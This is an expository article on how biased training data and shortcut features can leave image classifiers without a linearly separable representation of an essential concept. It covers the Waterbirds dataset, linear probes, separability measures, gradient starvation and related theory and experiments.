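# How biased training data can leave a neural network without a separable representation of an essential concept

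## Concepts, activations and what separable means

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to assign a label, such as "waterbird", to an input, such as a photograph. Those examples may be a skewed sample of the world. If nearly every waterbird in them is shown on water, a network can score well by distinguishing water from land, and its training does little to make it detect the bird. Such a network may end up with no internal quantity that distinguishes waterbirds from other birds. Another network may detect the bird quite well and still base its label on the water. The two networks can look identical from their outputs, since they fail on the same pictures, but they need different tests and repairs. Researchers disagree about how often each case occurs.

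A *concept*, in this literature, is a property of an input that a person can name and label, such as "striped" or "has webbed feet". *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews the kinds used in image studies: scenes, whole objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. An *essential concept*, which many papers call the core feature, determines the correct class and still does so when the data change. A *shortcut*, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data without determining it. *Dataset bias* is a skew in how often concepts, labels and their combinations appear in the training data.

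### The Waterbirds data

Much of the research on shortcuts uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They took an existing collection of bird photographs that included an outline of each bird, cut the birds out, and pasted them onto photographs from an existing collection of places. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, from albatrosses to mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". The label depends only on the species, so bird type is the essential concept. Background is the shortcut, because 95% of the training images of each bird type show the matching background.

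| Training images | Water background | Land background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 | 1,113 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 | 3,682 |

Published accounts differ on which count belongs to which group. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four numbers in an order that would make waterbirds on water the largest group and landbirds on water the smallest. The original paper by Sagawa and colleagues rules this out. It gives waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images. If 56 is about 5% of the waterbirds, there are roughly 1,100 waterbirds in all, which fits 1,057 on water but not 3,498. The labelled tables in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) and *Mind the GAP* (2024) also agree with the assignment above.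 The error does not change which two groups Kirichenko and colleagues treat as minorities.

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly and the other 240 incorrectly. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut where a model does worst, which is zero for this rule.

In the validation and test images, each bird type appears equally often on both backgrounds, so background no longer predicts bird type and the background rule's accuracy drops to 50%. *Mind the GAP* lists 642 waterbirds and 2,255 landbirds on each background in the test set. These sets are not *group-balanced* in the strict sense, which would require all four groups to be the same size. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their training proportions when they compute average test accuracy, so a published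 average can be high even when accuracy on the worst group is very poor. Some labels are also wrong, as Hill and colleagues note, so a perfect score would be suspicious.

### Layers and activations

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers the previous layer produced and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its *activations*.

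In ResNet-50, the image network that Sagawa, Kirichenko, Hill and their colleagues all trained on Waterbirds, an image enters as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The last of the network's sixteen main blocks produces a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 values at each position, and averaging over the grid leaves 2,048 numbers per image. The output layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest sum.

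The network up to a layer with *m* units maps each input to a list of *m* numbers, which is a point in an *m*-dimensional *activation space*. Whether the layer represents a concept depends on where the points for inputs with the concept lie relative to the points for inputs without it.

Later layers of a network cannot add information about the input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, explain this with the data processing inequality, which states that if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then *Z* carries no more information about *X* than *Y* does. Any information about the bird in a late layer was therefore already in the pixels. They give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as a page of hexadecimal code. The page contains at least as much information as the picture, but it would not help someone on the savannah recognise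 a lion.

Later layers can improve the form of the information. Alain and Bengio took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each block. The error on unseen images was 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. The output layer is also a linear classifier, so the network can properly use a concept in its prediction only if a linear classifier can extract that concept from the final activations.

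### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

Alain and Bengio called their classifiers *probes* and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. The network's weights stay frozen, so training a probe does not change the network. For *D* classes, the probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the vector of activations, *W* and *b* are the probe's weights and offsets, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe needs only one weight vector *w* and one number *b*, and it predicts "present" when *w·h* + *b* > 0. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. *Decodability* is a probe's accuracy in recovering the concept from activations outside its training set.

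The vector *w* is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points in the direction in which the evidence for the concept grows. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) call this vector a *concept activation vector*, or CAV. To find it, an analyst collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a second set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier as the probe to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The concept need not be among the labels on which the network trained, and some of the concept sets in the paper held only 30 pictures from a search engine.

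A CAV also lets researchers measure whether the rest of the network responds to the concept. Kim and colleagues measure how fast the score *h_k* for class *k* changes as an input's activations move along the CAV *v*. This rate is the directional derivative ∇*h_k · v*. A positive value for "zebra" and "striped" means that more stripedness, as the layer encodes it, raises the zebra score. A concept may be easy to decode from a layer even if the later layers hardly respond to it.

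Having a CAV for a concept proves very little, because a randomly chosen set of images also yields one, as Kim and colleagues warn. They therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its sensitivity results stay consistent.

### Separability, exactly and by degree

Two sets of points are *linearly separable* if some *w* and *b* give *w·h* + *b* > 0 for every point of one set and *w·h* + *b* < 0 for every point of the other. The boundary *w·h* + *b* = 0 is a *hyperplane*, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat 2,047-dimensional surface in the activation space of ResNet-50's last block.

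This definition is both too strict and too lax as a test for a concept. One mislabelled picture on the wrong side can break it, yet a space of *m* dimensions has room to separate any *m* + 1 points, however they are labelled, unless the points line up in some special way. If 60 photographs in a 2,048-dimensional space are labelled by coin toss, some hyperplane will almost certainly separate them without error. Random images yield a CAV for the same reason, so only its errors on images not used to fit it are evidence about the concept.

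In practice, separability is a matter of degree, and a simple model gives a way to measure it. Suppose the activations form two Gaussian clouds, one for inputs with the concept and one for inputs without it, with the same covariance matrix Σ (which describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together). Let Δ be the difference between the two means. The *Mahalanobis separation* *s*, defined by *s*² = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ, is the distance between the means in units of the clouds' spread.

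Because of covariance between units, a concept can be more separable in a layer than inspecting each unit on its own would reveal. Suppose a layer has two units. The first averages one unit higher when the concept is present, and the second has the same average either way, so it is useless on its own. Both fluctuate with a standard deviation of 1, and their fluctuations have a correlation of 0.8. The first unit alone gives a separation of 1. Subtracting 0.8 times the second unit from the first cancels much of the shared fluctuation, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.6 and raises the separation to 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

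Two measures of success follow from *s*. The first is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random input with the concept gets a higher score than a random input without it. For a linear score *w·h*, the difference between two such inputs is itself Gaussian, with mean *w·*Δ and variance 2*w*ᵀΣ*w*. The probability that it is positive is Φ(*w·*Δ / √(2*w*ᵀΣ*w*)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The direction *w* = Σ⁻¹Δ makes this as large as possible, and the result is

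best AUC = Φ(*s*/√2).

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) states this as the baseline for its theory of probes that test for social bias in language models.

The second measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on inputs with the concept and the accuracy on inputs without it. Its advantage over plain accuracy is easy to see in Waterbirds, where answering "landbird" to every training image is right 77% of the time and has a balanced accuracy of 50%. The best threshold lies halfway between the two means, *s*/2 standard deviations from each, so

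best balanced accuracy = Φ(*s*/2).

For *s* = 2, the best AUC is Φ(1.41) = 0.92 and the best balanced accuracy is Φ(1) = 0.84, so the same probe on the same layer can look excellent or middling depending on which metric a paper reports.

| Separation *s* | Best AUC | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

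Hai and Li add that under these assumptions no classifier, however complicated, can beat the linear one. Real activations do not always form two such clouds, so a linear probe may not settle whether a layer contains a concept.

### Information that no flat boundary can reach

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the classic example of a concept that a straight line can't separate. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and the second is 1 for a water background and 0 for land. One straight line separates the bird types, and another separates the backgrounds. A third concept, "the bird is out of place", holds when the two units differ, so it is present at (1,0) and (0,1) and absent at (0,0) and (1,1).

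No line separates these pairs. A separating line would need *w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0 for the two points with the concept, and adding these gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. It would also need *b* < 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0 for the other two points, and adding these gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* < 0, which contradicts the first sum. The best line classifies three of the four points correctly, but when the four points are equally common, every linear score has an AUC of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. Both pairs have the same mean, (½, ½), so the separation *s* between them is zero.

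Yet the two units together determine the concept completely. If a third unit holds the product of the first two, the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ equals 1 when the bird is out of place and 0 when it is not, so a flat boundary can separate the two cases. A further layer could compute this product. A linear probe's failure is therefore evidence only about flat boundaries in one layer, and the information may still be there.

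Real layers can show milder versions of the same problem. Hai and Li analyse activations that lie on a curved surface. Two groups of points on a sphere can be far apart along the surface, but a linear probe works with straight-line distance, which cannot exceed the sphere's diameter. The more tightly the surface curves, the lower the limit on the probe's performance. In their experiments, only linear probes had this limit. Concept activation regions, a variant of the CAV, replace the hyperplane with a curved boundary for such cases.

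### Four states of a concept in a layer

When a network trained on Waterbirds misclassifies a waterbird in a forest as a landbird, bird type may be in any of four states in the network's final activations.

The concept may be *absent* from a layer. For any fixed background, the activations then have the same distribution for waterbirds and landbirds, so no classifier, linear or otherwise, beats chance on group-balanced data. This definition requires balanced data because a probe on a layer that encodes only the background can still predict bird type with 95% accuracy on images in the training proportions, by guessing the bird type from the background. An earlier layer may still carry the concept, but by the data processing inequality, a later layer that depends only on this one cannot recover it.

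The concept may be *present but nonlinear*, as in the XOR example or when it lies on a strongly curved surface. A flexible classifier can then find the concept on balanced data, but a linear one does poorly. Because the network's output layer is linear, this can harm its predictions as much as if the concept were absent.

A concept may be *entangled* with another, so that the direction found for bird type, for example, also responds to the background. Some overlap is normal. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from orthogonal. The loss of accuracy depends on the angle between the shifts that the two concepts cause in the activations. Suppose changing the bird shifts the activations by 4 standard deviations, the noise is equal in all directions, and the angle between this shift and the background's has a cosine of 0.8.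 A linear detector that must not react to the background can use only the part of the bird's shift at right angles to the background's, which is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 standard deviations, so its best balanced accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.88. At an angle of zero, the detector has no signal left to use. Entanglement can also come from the examples used to fit the probe. If 95% of the waterbirds in them are on water, the fitted direction will tend to mix bird and background even where the layer separates the two. Using balanced examples fixes this.

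Finally, bird type may be *separable but unused*. A linear probe reads it well on balanced data, but the output layer gives it too little weight. Suppose the network's score for "waterbird" gains 1 for a waterbird and loses 1 for a landbird, but gains 3 for a water background and loses 3 for a land background. A waterbird in a forest then scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies it as a landbird even though its activations encode the bird type correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues report that class scores on Waterbirds come close to such a sum of a bird part and a background part, and they argue that much of the failure on standard benchmarks is of this sort. If they are right, replacing the output layer is enough to fix those failures, whereas a concept missing from the activations requires retraining the layers below.

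### Four kinds of dataset bias

The skews in training data that can leave a concept in one of these states fall under four headings.

- An easier predictor: a shortcut that is simpler to compute than the essential concept, and that nearly always agrees with the label, can bring the training error down before the network has learned the essential concept.
- Labels that merge groups: the label "waterbird" covers albatrosses and mallards alike, so the training objective gives a network no direct reason to tell them apart, even if a later task depends on the difference.
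- Rarity: a concept that appears in only a few images contributes little to the average error that training reduces, and a network can fit those few images by memorising them.
- Constant co-occurrence: if every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, no training image would show which of the two properties the label follows.

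## How an easy predictor stops a harder concept from being learned

The usual training objective for a classifier is the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes amounts to the logistic loss. Code the label as *y* = +1 or −1, and let *f* be the network's score for the first class minus its score for the second. The product *m* = *y·f* is the example's *margin*. It is positive when the network classifies the example correctly, and it grows with the network's confidence. The loss on the example is

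log(1 + exp(−*m*)).

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. By the chain rule, this derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the margin, times the rate at which the margin changes with the weight. The first of these has the size

1/(1 + exp(*m*)),

and it is the same for every weight in the network. It equals 0.5 at *m* = 0, 0.12 at *m* = 2 and 0.0067 at *m* = 5. An example with a margin of 5 therefore has about 75 times less pull on the weights than one with a margin of zero, whichever feature produced the margin. If the water behind a duck has already brought a photograph's margin to 5, the duck's webbed feet hardly affect training from then on.

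### A worked example with two features

A very small network is enough to see how far this can hold a concept back. It receives two features, and the sign of each always agrees with the label. The shortcut takes the values +3 and −3, and the essential concept takes the values +1 and −1. The larger scale makes the shortcut easier, because the same weight on it yields three times as much margin. Each feature *i*, with scale *a_i*, passes through its own hidden unit, with a weight *u_i* into the unit and a weight *v_i* out of it. All four weights start at 0.1. If *w_i* is the product *u_i v_i*, every example has the margin

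*m* = 3*w*₁ + *w*₂.

Let *g* stand for 1/(1 + exp(*m*)). With very small steps, gradient descent raises *u_i* at the rate *g a_i v_i* and *v_i* at the rate *g a_i u_i*. The two weights start equal, so they stay equal, and each grows in proportion to its own size. The solution is

*u_i* = 0.1 exp(*a_i G*) and *w_i* = 0.01 exp(2*a_i G*),

where *G* is *g* accumulated over the training so far. The two features affect each other only through *G*, which nearly stops growing once either of them has produced a large margin.

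The shortcut contributes a margin of 5 once *w*₁ has grown from 0.01 to 1.67, a factor of 167. This growth requires exp(6*G*) = 167, so *G* = 0.85. Over the same training, the concept's product *w*₂ grows by a factor of exp(2*G*), which is the cube root of 167, or 5.5. It ends at 0.055, so the hidden weight *u*₂, which is its square root, ends at 0.23. If the network had trained on the concept alone until the margin reached 5, the hidden weight would have been √5 = 2.24.

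How well a probe can read the concept then depends on noise, because real hidden units also respond to things like lighting, posture and clutter. The training calculation leaves out this noise, but suppose it has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the concept's hidden unit. The unit averages +0.23 for one value of the concept and −0.23 for the other, so the separation *s* is 0.47/0.5 = 0.94, and the best AUC is Φ(0.94/√2) = 0.75.

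| The concept's hidden unit | Before training | Trained with the shortcut | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the margin | 0.01 | 0.055 | 5 |
| Hidden weight | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.24 |
| Separation *s* | 0.4 | 0.94 | 8.9 |
| Best AUC | 0.61 | 0.75 | nearly 1 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 0.58 | 0.68 | nearly 1 |

After training, the network still represents the concept, but weakly relative to the noise. The concept's hidden weight more than doubled, and without noise a probe would read it perfectly, since any nonzero weight keeps +1 and −1 apart. With noise, a new output layer reading the same unit could not exceed a balanced accuracy of 0.68, so in practice the weak representation can be nearly as bad as none.

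Training for longer barely increases the concept's contribution. Raising the shortcut's contribution from 5 to 10 takes about fifty times as long as reaching 5 did, but the concept's contribution rises only from 0.055 to 0.069. The shortcut's contribution would have to reach 30,000 for the concept's product to reach 1.

This result depends heavily on the starting weights. If all four had started at 1, as they might in a network already trained on other pictures, the concept's hidden weight would be 1.09 by the time the shortcut contributed 5, and a probe would have an AUC of 0.999. An easy predictor can stop a network from learning to detect a concept, but in this example it does not weaken a detector that already exists.

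### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) give the one-feature version of this calculation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. For an input of length *a* and balanced starting weights, they found that the margin grows at the rate 2*a·m*/(1 + exp(*m*)), the same rate as above when only one feature is present. The resulting learning curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then flattening. They also showed that the time a network needs to reach a given confidence on a class is roughly inversely proportional to the length of that class's inputs and to its share of the data.

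These authors introduced the name *gradient starvation* for cases in which the most frequent features in a dataset prevent the network from learning others that are equally informative but less frequent. They admit that their proofs need very strong assumptions. Any two inputs from the same class must point in broadly similar directions, and inputs from different classes must not. To derive the exact learning curve, they also assume that each class consists of a single input repeated many times. Under these conditions the classes are separable before training begins, so the proofs leave out most of what a deep network has to do.

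Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea from frequent features to strong ones and demonstrated it with points in a plane. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes. In one arrangement, no straight line could divide the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, which opened a gap of 0.1 between the classes. This made the task easier, but the network learned a worse boundary, which relied on the horizontal coordinate alone and ran very close to the points. The curved boundary did not return with longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, or a different optimiser or architecture.

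Their formal definition begins with a table that has one row for each training example. The row lists how fast the network's output on that example changes with each weight at the start of training, multiplied by the label *y*. A singular value decomposition splits this table into independent patterns, and each pattern is a *feature*. Its singular value *s_j* is the feature's strength. The network's response to the feature, *z_j*, is a weighted sum of the margins over the examples, with weights that reflect how much of the feature each example contains. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

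d*z_j*\*/d(*s_i*²) < 0,

where the star marks the value at the end of training. In other words, making feature *i* stronger leaves the trained network responding less to feature *j*. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength, with the stronger starving the weaker, when the features overlap slightly in the examples that contain them.

The proof assumes the *neural tangent kernel* regime, an idealisation in which the network is so wide that each weight barely moves and the output is a linear function of the weights. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it is poorly suited to a question about representations, because hidden activations hardly change during training and a linear probe on them would do about as well after training as before. The theorem therefore describes how the output responds to a feature and cannot establish that a hidden layer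 has failed to develop one. That failure can happen in the worked example because the network's weights start small and grow many times over.

The remedy they propose is *spectral decoupling*. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs, so that the loss on an example becomes

log(1 + exp(−*m*)) + (*λ*/2)*f* ².

The logistic loss pushes the margin up with force 1/(1 + exp(*m*)), and the penalty pushes it down with force *λm*. With *λ* = 0.1, the two balance at a margin of 1.63 for every example. The penalty therefore pulls back examples that the strong feature has carried past 1.63, and examples that it leaves below 1.63 keep contributing gradient. In the plane, the horizontal coordinate alone gives some points much larger margins than others. The network also needs the vertical coordinate to even them out, and it learned the curved boundary when trained with the penalty.

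Spectral decoupling works only if the shortcut leaves the margins uneven. In the worked example, all training examples have the same margin, so the shortcut can satisfy the penalty by itself. With *λ* = 0.1, training would stop when the concept contributed 0.038, less than the 0.055 it reached without the penalty. The definition of a feature also reflects this limit, because two properties that rise and fall together across all the training examples form a single pattern in the table, which the decomposition cannot separate.

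### When some examples contradict the shortcut

Waterbirds is a less extreme case, because 240 of its 4,795 training images contradict the background rule. Let *q* be the share of training examples on which the shortcut points to the wrong label, here 0.05. Suppose a network uses only the background and gives every matching image a margin of 5 and every exception −5. The 4,555 matching images then contribute 4,555 × 0.0067 = 30 units of gradient in favour of the background, while the 240 exceptions contribute 240 × 0.993 = 238 units against it. Training will reduce the network's reliance on the background until the two sides balance at margins of ±log((1 − *q*)/*q*), or ±2.94, where each side contributes 228 units.

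Matching images and exceptions both push the network to learn bird type, because a bird detector raises the margins of both. Their contributions add up to 456, or 0.095 per image. Without a shortcut, the figure at the start of training would be 0.5 per image. The network therefore keeps learning bird type, but at about 19% of the normal speed.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the general form of this slowdown. The gradient towards the essential concept shrinks to 4*q*(1 − *q*) times its normal size, which is 0.36 for *q* = 0.1 and 0.04 for *q* = 0.01. It vanishes only at *q* = 0. They assume that one part of the network has already learned the best prediction the shortcut alone allows, while the rest still outputs roughly zero.

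Experiments on artificial data tested this slowdown using parities for both the concept and the shortcut. A parity of degree *d* is the product of *d* inputs that are each +1 or −1. No smaller subset of those inputs predicts the product, so high-degree parities are very hard to learn. A two-layer network with 100 hidden units learned the concept more slowly when the shortcut was simpler, and even a shortcut nearly as complex as the concept caused some delay. Making the shortcut more reliable had little effect up to a threshold, after which training time rose sharply. The network still eventually learned the concept perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time.

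In these experiments, the shortcut delayed learning of the concept but never prevented it. However, the network was trained on fresh examples at every step. With a limited dataset, Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the concept was associated with worse final performance. A likely reason is that a network can memorise a few hundred exceptions, after which their gradient fades as well. Network size can also matter. In their analysis, hidden units that have specialised in the shortcut receive no gradient towards the concept, so a small network may have too few units left to learn it.

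Their theory does not cover the whole of training, and it assumes that separate groups of units handle the two features. It also assumes that the network learns the shortcut first, which was not always true in their experiments. On "staircase" functions, the network learned the concept and the shortcut at the same time. These functions are sums of parities of rising degree, in which learning each parity makes the next easier to learn. They consider staircase functions closer to real data than plain parities are.

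### Which feature gets ahead at the start

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a simple condition for the shortcut to take an early lead. They describe the concept and the shortcut by strengths *β*_c and *β*_s, which measure how strongly a training step on one example moves the output on others through that feature. At the first moment of training, the part of the output that depends on the concept grows at the rate *β*_c/2 and the part that depends on the shortcut at *β*_s(1 − 2*q*)/2. The shortcut leads if

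*β*_s(1 − 2*q*) > *β*_c.

The factor 1 − 2*q* is the share of examples that agree with the shortcut minus the share that contradict it. Qiu and colleagues find the same factor in the initial gradients of their parity networks and suggest it as one reason for the threshold they observed. In the worked example, the strengths are proportional to the squares of the scales, so *β*_s is nine times *β*_c. The shortcut would therefore lead at the start unless it was wrong on at least 44% of the examples.

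When the condition holds, the average margin on the exceptions initially falls below zero, so their loss rises while the loss on the other examples falls. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, and it behaved much as this predicts. They split images of landbirds on land into bird and background and recorded the network's scores for each part during training. The background scores settled much sooner than the bird scores.

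This theorem provides only limited support for the claim that a shortcut stops a concept from being learned. It covers only a short period of unspecified length at the start of training. The shortcut is learned faster then, but it does not yet slow the learning of the concept, whose rate, *β*_c/2, does not depend on the shortcut. The proof also uses the neural tangent kernel regime and gives each feature its own set of weights, whereas the features in a deep network share most of theirs.

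### A proof for networks whose hidden layer changes

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer ReLU network whose hidden layer is free to change. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together on the logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step. An input is a list of *d* values, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, so neither predicts it alone. The third value is a shortcut that equals the label except on a share *q* of the examples, and the remaining values are noise.

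They prove that, with high probability, the network classifies almost all examples that fit the shortcut correctly and almost all exceptions incorrectly. This holds even after enough steps that the network would have learned XOR had the shortcut been absent. The proof tracks the weights through three stages.

1. In a very short opening stage, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight.
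2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar percentage rate, but the shortcut gets a head start larger by a factor of about √*d*.
3. For most of training, the margins on ordinary examples are large and positive, and those on the exceptions are about equally large and negative. The factor that governs the growth of the XOR weights shrinks exponentially as these margins rise, so the weights end up only modestly larger than they began.

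In the proof, once the shortcut dominates every hidden unit's input, the shortcut's value alone determines which ReLU units are active for all but a vanishing share of inputs. Each active unit is then a linear function of the first two values, and no weighted sum of such units can produce their XOR. A linear probe for XOR would therefore have an AUC of one half among examples with the same shortcut value. The activations still faintly encode the two values, so the concept is present but nonlinear. Unlike the two theorems in the neural tangent kernel regime, this one describes a hidden layer from which a linear output cannot recover the concept.

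The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that *q* is much smaller than 1/log *d*, so the share of exceptions shrinks to zero as *d* grows. Because this condition only describes a limit, it does not establish whether the 5% in Waterbirds counts as small. The theorem also needs small starting weights, large batches and a small learning rate, and it describes the network after a set number of steps, not after unlimited training. The proof does not cover deeper networks, finite datasets or natural images.

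If *q* stays fixed, the outcome can change. In simulations with *d* = 100, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that with enough exceptions the shortcut weights first overshot and then shrank, and several hidden units picked up XOR around step 500. The network kept the shortcut as well, in separate units. They have no full proof for this case, only an analysis of a single idealised unit. In that analysis, the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight at the time

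*τ* = log(√*γ*/*w*₀) / (2*q*(1 − *q*)*γ*), with *γ* = log((1 − *q*)/*q*),

where *w*₀ is the XOR weight at the start of this stage and *τ* is the number of steps times the learning rate. For *w*₀ = 0.01, the three sets of results compare as follows.

| Share of exceptions *q* | Strength ratio *β*_s/*β*_c above which the shortcut leads at the start (Fazla and Hashemi) | Gradient towards the concept, relative to normal (Qiu and colleagues) | Time until XOR overtakes the shortcut (LaBonte and Muthukumar) |
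|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 | 0.75 | 11 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 0.36 | 13 |
| 5% | 1.11 | 0.19 | 18 |
| 1% | 1.02 | 0.040 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 1.002 | 0.0040 | 404 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | never |

The last two columns come from different idealisations, but both imply that when the training data contains exceptions, the easy predictor delays learning of the harder concept rather than preventing it permanently. The delay is modest with 5% exceptions and very long with 0.1%. Whether a real network eventually learns the concept depends on when training stops, whether the network memorises the exceptions first, and how noisy each feature is, so the concept's decodability has to be measured in the trained network.

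### Whether a larger learning rate can prevent the loss

If exceptions to the shortcut sustain a concept's gradient, a training procedure that gives them more influence might let the network learn the concept without new data. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, report that raising the learning rate has this effect. They trained networks on several datasets with shortcuts, usually until training accuracy reached 100%, and varied the learning rate up to the point where training broke down. Networks trained with larger learning rates were more accurate on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

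Across all the experiments, the choice of learning rate changed test accuracy by up to about 50%. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour matches the digit in 97.5% of the training images, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst learning rates was about 4% for a simple fully connected network, 23% for a ResNet-18 and 31% for a ResNet-50. On a ResNet-18, adjusting the learning rate worked at least as well as adjusting any of the other settings tested, including batch size, momentum, weight penalties and a loss designed for rare difficult examples.

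Barsbey and colleagues propose a mechanism that follows from the gradient formula. Large steps make the network's weights and scores grow quickly. While the network still relies on the shortcut, larger scores make it confidently wrong on the exceptions. With 2.5% exceptions and margins of ±1, the exceptions supply about 7% of the total gradient. With margins of ±5 they supply 79%, which is enough to stop the network from relying on the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues prove that the exceptions' loss comes to dominate as the scores grow, provided that the network is following the shortcut. In their experiments, the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training was strongly correlated with final test accuracy.

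This is good evidence that the damage is partly avoidable, and it means that a result obtained at one learning rate may not hold at another. It is weaker evidence about separability. The researchers measured how much a network used the essential concept by computing how selectively each unit in the last hidden layer responded to one class on unbiased data. Selectivity rose with the learning rate, but they did not fit a probe for the concept, so a network trained at a low learning rate might still have encoded it less selectively. They also describe their account as far from a complete explanation of the training dynamics. In addition, the mechanism depends on training examples that the easy predictor misclassifies. In the experiment with points in a plane, the horizontal coordinate classifies every training point correctly, so there are no confident mistakes for a higher learning rate to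 amplify.

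## Experiments on whether the essential concept is lost or only ignored

The theory of learning dynamics doesn't settle whether a network will learn the essential concept, because a shortcut can slow that learning slightly or so much that training ends first. Starting in 2020, researchers tested this by training networks on deliberately biased data and fitting probes for the concept that competed with the shortcut. The first of these experiments found that training had failed to develop some concepts and had partly erased others. In 2022, a second group replied that networks trained on the standard benchmarks usually did represent the concept, but their output layers gave it too little weight.

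### Early evidence for loss

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images that each show one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of the three properties. They froze the weights and fitted linear probes for all three. The images used for the probes combined the properties at random, so a probe could not score well on shape by using the colour.

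A probe on the last convolutional layer of either network could identify colour perfectly even before the network was trained. Shape came second and texture third, both above the chance level of 14%. In another set of images, a large letter was made up of small copies of a different letter. A probe on the same layer of an untrained AlexNet could identify either letter with over 60% accuracy, although chance was about 4%. Random weights can preserve information about their inputs even though they mix them. Because untrained networks already score above chance, chance is the wrong baseline for judging what training has added.

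Training a network on one property made that property easier to decode than before training. The other properties became harder to decode, though accuracy stayed above chance. Hermann and Lampinen then made two properties redundant by giving every shape its own colour, so either was enough to predict the label. The trained AlexNet encoded colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In two of the three layers they probed, shape was harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture were redundant, the network favoured shape, and texture fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer. ResNet-50 also favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which is the order of how easily the three can be decoded from untrained networks.

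The two-feature example in the previous section could not produce such a decline, because it gave each feature its own hidden unit and the concept's weight could only grow. In a real network the features share weights, so changes that help the network detect colour can overwrite weights that encoded shape. Narrow layers may also contribute, since Hermann and Lampinen reduced AlexNet's later layers to as few as 29 units. They left the effect of width as an open question, but shape also declined in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which they did not narrow, and in the final layer of ResNet-50.

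None of these properties disappeared completely. Stronger evidence for loss came from an artificial task in which the network learned an easier feature at the expense of a more predictive one. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 entries carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard one, the XOR of two entries. The XOR feature matched the label in 90% of the examples. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy feature matched the label, from 50% to 100%, and trained a five-layer network on 256 examples.

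When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on XOR, even though a classifier that used XOR alone would be right 90% of the time. Adding the easy feature could not improve on 90%, because a classifier that saw both features should follow XOR whenever they disagreed.

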